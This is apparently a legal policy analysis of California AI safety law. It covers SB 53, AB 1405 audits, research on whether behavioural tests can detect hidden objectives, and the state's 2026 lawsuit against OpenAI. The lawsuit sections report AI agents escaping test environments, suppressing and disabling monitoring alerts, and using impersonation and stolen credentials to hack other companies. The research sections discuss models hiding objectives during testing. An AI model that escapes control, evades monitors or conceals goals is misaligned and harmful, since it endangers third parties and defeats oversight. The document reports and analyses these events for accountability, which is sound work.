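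Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must first register with the same agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count, but testing whether its model can help make a weapon probably would not. These audits would therefore be more useful for checking claims under the compliance clause than for checking claims about how dangerous a model is.

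If the audit covers internal safety protocols, a registered auditor will have to report whether the company has followed them. The auditor must also disclose material gaps in the evidence or access it received. The report goes to the company, and no one has to publish it or send it to the state, but the auditor has to keep the report and its supporting records for at least ten years, and the Attorney General could subpoena them. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report the auditor's violations, but it does not specifically protect them if they report that the audited company lied.

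These rules give developers a reason to hire an auditor and a reason not to. A favourable report would help a company show that its claims were reasonable, but an unfavourable one would prove that it had been warned. An earlier version of SB 813 offered a stronger incentive. According to a summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that meets a recognised standard is relevant in a suit over harm but does not decide it. A court would probably give an audit similar weight when judging whether a safety claim was reasonable.

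SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later, requires operators of companion chatbots to commission independent child-safety audits, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Those audits do not concern catastrophic risk.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of the largest developers from 2028. California's Legislature dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 that would have begun in 2030. Since these companies generally do business nationwide, most will probably have to undergo the Illinois audits whatever California does. If an auditor finds that a company has not followed its framework, California's Attorney General could ask the company for the report and compare it with the company's public statements.

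### What tests of behaviour cannot show

An auditor may be unable to check some claims even when the client cooperates. Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) that this is true of several claims about catastrophic risk.

They start with questions that governments now ask, such as whether a model has hidden objectives or shows early signs of escaping human control. Most of the available evidence comes from giving the model tasks, or trying to provoke it, and recording what it does. Such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. More tests do not solve this if the model can recognise them and behave well in each.

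Testers would then have to look inside the model to tell the two apart. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. But independent evaluators seldom get the access that such work needs, and no current law guarantees it. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that many safety claims have only "fragile" support. Such a claim may be true, but either outsiders cannot reproduce the check or the evidence does not justify the conclusion.

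They give SB 53 their worst rating, partly because they misread it. They write that the act has no civil penalties, although it does. They also think it requires developers to establish that dangerous properties are absent, but it requires them to summarise their assessments and the results. A developer that writes "our tests cannot rule out hidden objectives" has complied. Their argument is therefore stronger against confident safety claims than against the law's reporting rules.

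The best reply is that safety evidence does not have to be proof. Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based on probabilities, which behavioural tests can also provide. If a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 independent tests, one can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 0.3% of tests of the same kind. Seth and Sankarapu accept such evidence for well-defined claims, such as how a model handles specified inputs. They respond that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions aircraft face, while AI has no comparable limits. The 0.3% figure also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests, which a hidden objective would put in doubt.

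The reply works for many statements that developers publish, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter blocked in a test, but not for an unqualified claim that a model has no hidden objectives.

Looking inside a model may not settle the matter either. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a probe can pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's unsafe behaviour. They propose voluntary trials that combine three kinds of internal evidence, and think governments should ask for narrower claims if the trials fail.

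### How much access an auditor needs

Goyal and colleagues measured how much deeper access to a model helps auditors. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model's internal activity each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing capacity |
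| Detecting that a developer reported the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal activity, especially in early layers |
| Detecting lies in a model's replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from queries and computing capacity |

The second task is the closest to a false statement under SB 53, because the developer passes off one result as another. The auditor's access was decisive in that task, which suggests that an auditor who sees only a model's answers would struggle to catch a developer that falsifies them. A real audit of a frontier model would be much harder, because the experiment used small models built for the purpose and the researchers knew the right answers when they trained the auditors.

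The results on lying also qualify Seth and Sankarapu's case for looking inside models. More access did not always help when the auditors faced kinds of lies they had not trained on, though more computing capacity did. Goyal and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors could sometimes substitute one resource for another, such as allowing more queries when a company refuses to reveal its model's internals. This looks least promising when the auditor suspects the company of manipulating the evidence.

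### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose a developer announces, "Our model has no hidden objectives." If no test can settle the question and no employee or email contradicts the claim, the Attorney General probably could not prove it false. The developer would then not need the good-faith exemption, which matters only when a statement is false or misleading.

The state would do better to argue that the announcement is misleading. A flat denial implies that the company has evidence for it. If the company's tests could not have detected a hidden objective, the denial misleads readers about how much the company knows, even if the model has no such objective. The Attorney General could show this from the test records without determining the model's objectives.

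The developer would then have to argue that its confidence was reasonable. It might say that it used the best tests available and that its competitors rely on the same ones. That is a good defence of "We looked for hidden objectives and found none", but it does little to justify the flat denial, since even the best available test may not be able to show whether a model has hidden objectives.

Research such as Seth and Sankarapu's makes overconfidence harder to excuse, though a single position paper does not establish a consensus. A company's own admissions would be stronger evidence. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it could no longer use its quick biology tests to argue strongly that the risk from its models was low. If it later cited the same tests as proof of low risk, the Attorney General could quote that passage against it. From 2029, a registered auditor's report could be used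 the same way, because it will have to list what the auditor was unable to examine.

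## November 2026: California sues over safety claims under an older law

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accused the company of endangering the public with its tests and of misleading people about how safe the tests were. California was the first state to sue over cyberattacks by AI models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations.

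### The investigation

Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by early September, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), in which the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks relayed a Politico report. OpenAI was already bound by an agreement he had signed in 2025 when he cleared its corporate restructuring. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta also said he was watching whether the wider industry obeyed state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights.

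His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company looked forward to continuing to work with the office and would provide information about the incident, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

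Bonta gives a very different account of what followed. He alleges that OpenAI handed over public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If both allegations are true, OpenAI obstructed two of the main ways the state could learn that a safety claim was false.

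If a company withholds subpoenaed documents, the Attorney General has to ask a court to order it to comply, and the company can object that the subpoena is too broad or covers privileged material. Suing gives the state another way to get evidence, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and testimony from the other under a judge's supervision.

### The assurances in dispute

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". It also allegedly promised both robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage. Bonta calls these statements misleading to customers and the public.

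He points out that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. NPR reported that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

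The phrase "constant oversight" is specific enough to check. OpenAI could argue that it was true if its monitoring software ran throughout the tests but missed the escape. But many readers would probably imagine people watching the tests. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If OpenAI did the same, the state could call the phrase misleading even if the software ran the whole time.

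Bonta cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is less useful for proving that an assurance OpenAI gave in the spring was false at the time, because the state would have to show that the weakness already existed then.

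OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. The incidents OpenAI counted were not necessarily confirmed cyberattacks. Whether the figure of 27 misled anyone depends on how OpenAI presented it. Saying "We have found 27 incidents" would be a half-truth if OpenAI already knew of more than 80, but it would not be a half-truth to present the 27 as examples, or to give an accurate count that later grew as OpenAI went through more logs.

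Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, which he does not name in the complaint's introduction. If one of them was the framework OpenAI published under SB 53 in May, the company may also have breached its duty to comply with that framework, and good faith would not excuse the breach. If they were unpublished security rules, breaking them would not by itself violate SB 53. It could still help prove deception, because a company that knows its staff are ignoring its security rules has little basis for telling the public that its tests are secure.

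Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. This reply may help OpenAI show that its tests were no more dangerous than its competitors', but it does not answer the charge of deception. Whatever its competitors do, a company that promises to contain its tests has to do so or stop making the promise.

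### Whether SB 53 is part of the case

A suit under the UCL can still rely on SB 53. The UCL forbids "unlawful" business practices, so the state could allege that OpenAI's statements were unlawful because they violated SB 53's ban.

*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed public outline of the complaint's legal grounds. According to the post, the UCL claim alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, committed fraudulent acts that included misleading statements about safety, and acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without matching safeguards. SB 53 does not appear in the post or in the main news reports of the suit. The post may leave out secondary grounds, however, so it is unclear whether the complaint cites SB 53.

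Even if the complaint leaves SB 53 out, the state may be able to add it later. In California a plaintiff can amend a complaint once without the court's permission early in a case, and can ask for permission after that. The state might wait until OpenAI turns over its test logs before deciding whether it can prove a violation.

### What the UCL forbids

The UCL covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of these. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the California Supreme Court explained that a business practice is "unlawful" if it violates another law, and that the violation can support a separate claim under the UCL. For example, a restaurant that breaks a food safety law may also be violating the UCL. In the suit against OpenAI, the other law seems to be public nuisance law.

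"Unfair" covers practices that no other law specifically forbids, and California courts disagree about how to judge them. Under one standard, courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Under another, they ask whether the practice goes against a public policy found in a particular statute or regulation. Under the first standard, OpenAI could argue that companies have to test dangerous abilities to defend against them. The state could accept that and still object to how OpenAI ran its tests. Under the second, the state might cite SB 53 as evidence of California's policy without having to prove that OpenAI violated it.

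A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to prove the elements of ordinary fraud, such as that the speaker knew the statement was false or that a victim relied on it. But it must show more than that the statement might fool a few unusually gullible people. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a man blamed his bleeding ulcer on a painkiller advertised as gentler on the stomach than aspirin. A California appeals court held that an advertisement must be likely to mislead a significant portion of the consumers it is aimed at, acting reasonably.

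According to Vinyas, Bonta's fraud claim covers OpenAI's statements and also the agents' use of impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials to enter other companies' systems. The argument about the agents is less certain because they deceived login pages, which are not members of the public, although the people who run them are. SB 53's ban could not cover the agents' conduct because it applies only to a developer's statements.

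| | SB 53's ban | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the statement | Catastrophic risk from frontier models, its management, or a large developer's framework | Anything said in the course of business |
| What the state must show | The statement was materially false or misleading | The statement was likely to deceive the public |
| Honest, reasonable mistakes | Exempt | Not exempt, though good faith may affect the remedy |
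| Who may sue | The Attorney General, for the penalty | The Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property |
| Court orders | None in SB 53 itself | Injunctions and restitution; also disgorgement in suits by the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | $2,500 per violation, for any business, and only in suits by public prosecutors |

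SB 53 is broader in one respect because its ban covers lies in a developer's confidential summary for OES, as long as they concern one of the listed subjects. The UCL's test for fraud is a poor fit for such lies because no member of the public reads them.

### Why California may have chosen the UCL

News reports of the suit give no explanation from Bonta's office for the choice of law, so the reasons that follow are inferences. Before SB 53 took effect, however, the office had made clear that it planned to apply several decades-old laws, including the UCL, to AI systems, MLex reported.

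California most likely sued under the UCL because that law only requires it to show that OpenAI's assurances about its test environments were deceptive. Under SB 53's risk clause, the state would have to connect those assurances to a risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, and the attack caused nothing close to that.

The dates of the statements may also matter, because the ban applies only to statements made since 1 January 2026, while the UCL allows suits over conduct from the past four years. Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave its assurances repeatedly, so some may predate the ban.

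Suing under the UCL also means that the state does not have to contest OpenAI's good faith to prove its claim. OpenAI's best defence under SB 53 might be that its engineers honestly and reasonably believed the test environment was secure. In *Cortez v. Purolator Air Filtration Products* (2000), a dispute over unpaid overtime, the California Supreme Court held that such considerations cannot defeat a UCL claim, although a judge may take them into account when choosing the remedy. The complaint's caption does not separately cite California's False Advertising Law, which covers only statements that a company knew, or should have known, were untrue or misleading. A claim under that law would also have led to a dispute over what OpenAI's staff believed.

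OpenAI might use SB 53's exemption as a defence in the UCL case. *Cel-Tech* bars UCL suits over conduct that the Legislature has clearly permitted, and OpenAI could argue that SB 53 permits honest and reasonable statements about catastrophic risk. But the *Cel-Tech* court distinguished between making conduct lawful and merely not making it unlawful. The exemption provides only that the ban "does not apply" to such statements, which is closer to not making them unlawful than to permitting them. SB 53 also preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so this defence would probably fail.

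California likely also chose the UCL for its remedies. SB 53 lets the state seek only a penalty, but under the UCL a judge can order a company to stop a practice and return the money it made from it. If a court found that 100,000 Californians had each paid $20 for a month of ChatGPT because of misleading safety claims, restitution would be $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

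Disgorgement, which makes a company give up profits from its misconduct, could cost more. The California Supreme Court held in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that private plaintiffs suing under the UCL can recover only money they are owed themselves, but California has let the Attorney General seek disgorgement since 2024. The state would still have to work out which profits came from misleading people about tests, and OpenAI would argue that its customers paid for a useful product.

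The public nuisance claim could also be expensive for OpenAI. Under California law, a nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever is responsible to abate it. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an abatement order against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But OpenAI's alleged nuisance is mostly a danger of future attacks, which is harder to define than lead paint in homes. Bonta wants an order making OpenAI test and develop its models safely, but the order would need much more specific terms for a court to tell whether OpenAI had obeyed.

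Finally, a UCL suit is less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A developer sued under SB 53 could defend itself by challenging the constitutionality of the law, which no court has yet reviewed. Courts have repeatedly upheld the UCL's treatment of deceptive business claims, and *Kasky v. Nike*, the case about Nike's statements about its factories, was partly a UCL suit. OpenAI could still argue that any assurances it gave in an essay about AI policy were not commercial speech.

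### $2,500 against $1 million

At $2,500 each, 400 violations of the UCL would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the complaint names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls, so 200 violations committed by both would be enough.

The maximum penalty therefore depends largely on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 losses of control as one unfair practice by both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted a violation by each defendant for every Californian who read a misleading assurance, and a million had, the maximum would be $5 billion. California courts have no fixed formula for counting violations, but the court in the Johnson & Johnson case accepted about 240,000. A penalty in the billions is unlikely, because the UCL requires judges to consider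 the seriousness and persistence of the misconduct and the defendant's wealth, among other factors, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines.

OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, and later press reports give much higher figures. At $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $2,500 in about four seconds and $1 million in about 26 minutes. The $400,000 total would equal about ten minutes of revenue, and the $5 billion total would equal three months. SB 53's penalty for a single lie is much larger, but the UCL's penalty can grow with the size of the audience, and SB 53's probably cannot.

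### The advocacy groups' suit

Four days before the state sued, a coalition of advocacy groups filed its own UCL suit in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The groups want an injunction rather than money. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names as co-plaintiffs Public Citizen, a national consumer group; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI. The coalition's lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, the nonprofit that supported California in xAI's appeal.

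The caption of the complaint cites only the UCL, and the introduction does not mention SB 53. It is not established whether the groups rely on SB 53 as the basis of an unlawful practice. They list incidents involving several companies' models, such as unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They argue that the companies do not fully understand their systems and cannot reliably control them.

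The groups write that the companies have been "frank" about the danger, and they use that frankness as evidence. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite the amended registration statement of 10 November for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warned that a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite.

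This could work against the purpose of SB 53's ban. Developers can be penalized by the state for playing down a danger, but describing it openly helps private plaintiffs argue that the developer knew the risk it was taking. That adds to the pressure on developers to say little, although securities law requires companies that sell shares to disclose serious risks.

### Whether private plaintiffs can enforce the ban

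SB 53 gives customers and campaign groups no right to sue over a false safety claim. The UCL might let them do so indirectly, by treating a violation of the ban as an unlawful practice.

California courts have often let plaintiffs sue under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) over violations of other laws that give them no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the state Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute gave private parties no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), it let customers base a UCL claim on a federal law about bank disclosures, even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under that law. The court reasoned that a UCL plaintiff enforces the UCL and only borrows the other law's standard.

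Developers would answer with *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), which concerned a part of the Insurance Code that private parties cannot enforce. The court let a policyholder sue her insurer under the UCL for false advertising, but it repeated that private plaintiffs may not base a UCL claim on conduct that violates only that part of the code. A developer could argue that the same limit applies to SB 53, because the Legislature let only the Attorney General enforce it.

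The wording of SB 53 favours private plaintiffs. The Attorney General's exclusive right to sue covers only actions to recover the civil penalty, which a private UCL plaintiff cannot collect anyway. California's Consumer Privacy Act expressly bars private suits under other laws based on its provisions, but SB 53 has no such rule. A court would therefore probably let private plaintiffs base UCL claims on the ban, though none has yet decided the question.

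They would then have to show standing. Stop Youth Addiction had lost nothing when it sued, but in 2004 California's voters passed Proposition 64, which barred such plaintiffs from suing under the UCL. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice.

Paying customers have the best chance of showing that they lost money because of a false safety claim. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The California Supreme Court held that they had lost money if they would not have bought the locks without the label. Similarly, a hospital could argue that it would have bought a different model if the developer had not falsely claimed to have tested its model for dangerous abilities. Someone who uses a free chatbot would probably fail because they paid nothing. A business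 hacked by escaped AI agents would have lost money, but usually because of the attack and not because it believed a false statement.

To sue under the UCL, an advocacy group needs losses of its own. In *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a union could not rely on its members' losses. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's referral policy. The same court held that this could count as lost money or property, provided the association was responding to a threat to its mission and had not spent the time on the lawsuit itself. The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of such spending in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), but that decision concerns federal courts, and the groups sued in a state court.

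This may be enough for the groups suing the five developers to challenge unsafe testing. Public Citizen would resemble the doctors' association if it had to move staff from other projects to help people affected by rogue agents. An organisation that exists to warn about AI would have more trouble showing that it wouldn't have done this work anyway.

Enforcing the ban would be harder for such groups. A private plaintiff who sues over a deceptive statement normally has to show that it relied on the statement, as the California Supreme Court held in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009). In *Durell v. Sharp Healthcare* (2010), a California appeals court extended this requirement to "unlawful" claims based on misrepresentation. Groups that have spent years arguing that AI companies are reckless are the most likely to notice a false safety assurance, but they can hardly claim to have believed it.

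Public prosecutors do not face these obstacles. The UCL lets district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities sue for penalties without showing any loss of their own, so they could try to enforce the ban even if the Attorney General did not. The UCL could also partly close SB 53's gap for smaller developers. If a smaller developer lied about catastrophic risk, a prosecutor could ask for $2,500 per violation and an order to correct the lie.

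### Where the suits stand

No answer, motion or ruling has been reported in either suit. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served with the complaint. In the latest reported development in the state's case, Bonta repeated in a 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

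Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. California makes these orders easier for governments to get. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a government shows that it will probably win a case under a law that provides for injunctions, the court presumes that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can then try to show that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI would argue this if the state asked the court to stop its tests, but the argument would be much harder to make against an order to correct a misleading statement.

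Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Florida and Texas have also sued. According to Vinyas, most of these suits allege that OpenAI wronged ChatGPT's customers by hiding the incidents and what they implied about its models' safety. Some of the states want OpenAI to disclose incidents, or to stop developing new models until outsiders have verified its safeguards. These states cannot collect penalties under SB 53, because only California's Attorney General can seek them.

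No publicly known lawsuit or penalty has been based on SB 53's ban. The most prominent accusation under the act is still the Midas Project's, over GPT-5.3-Codex, and it has not led to a reported case.
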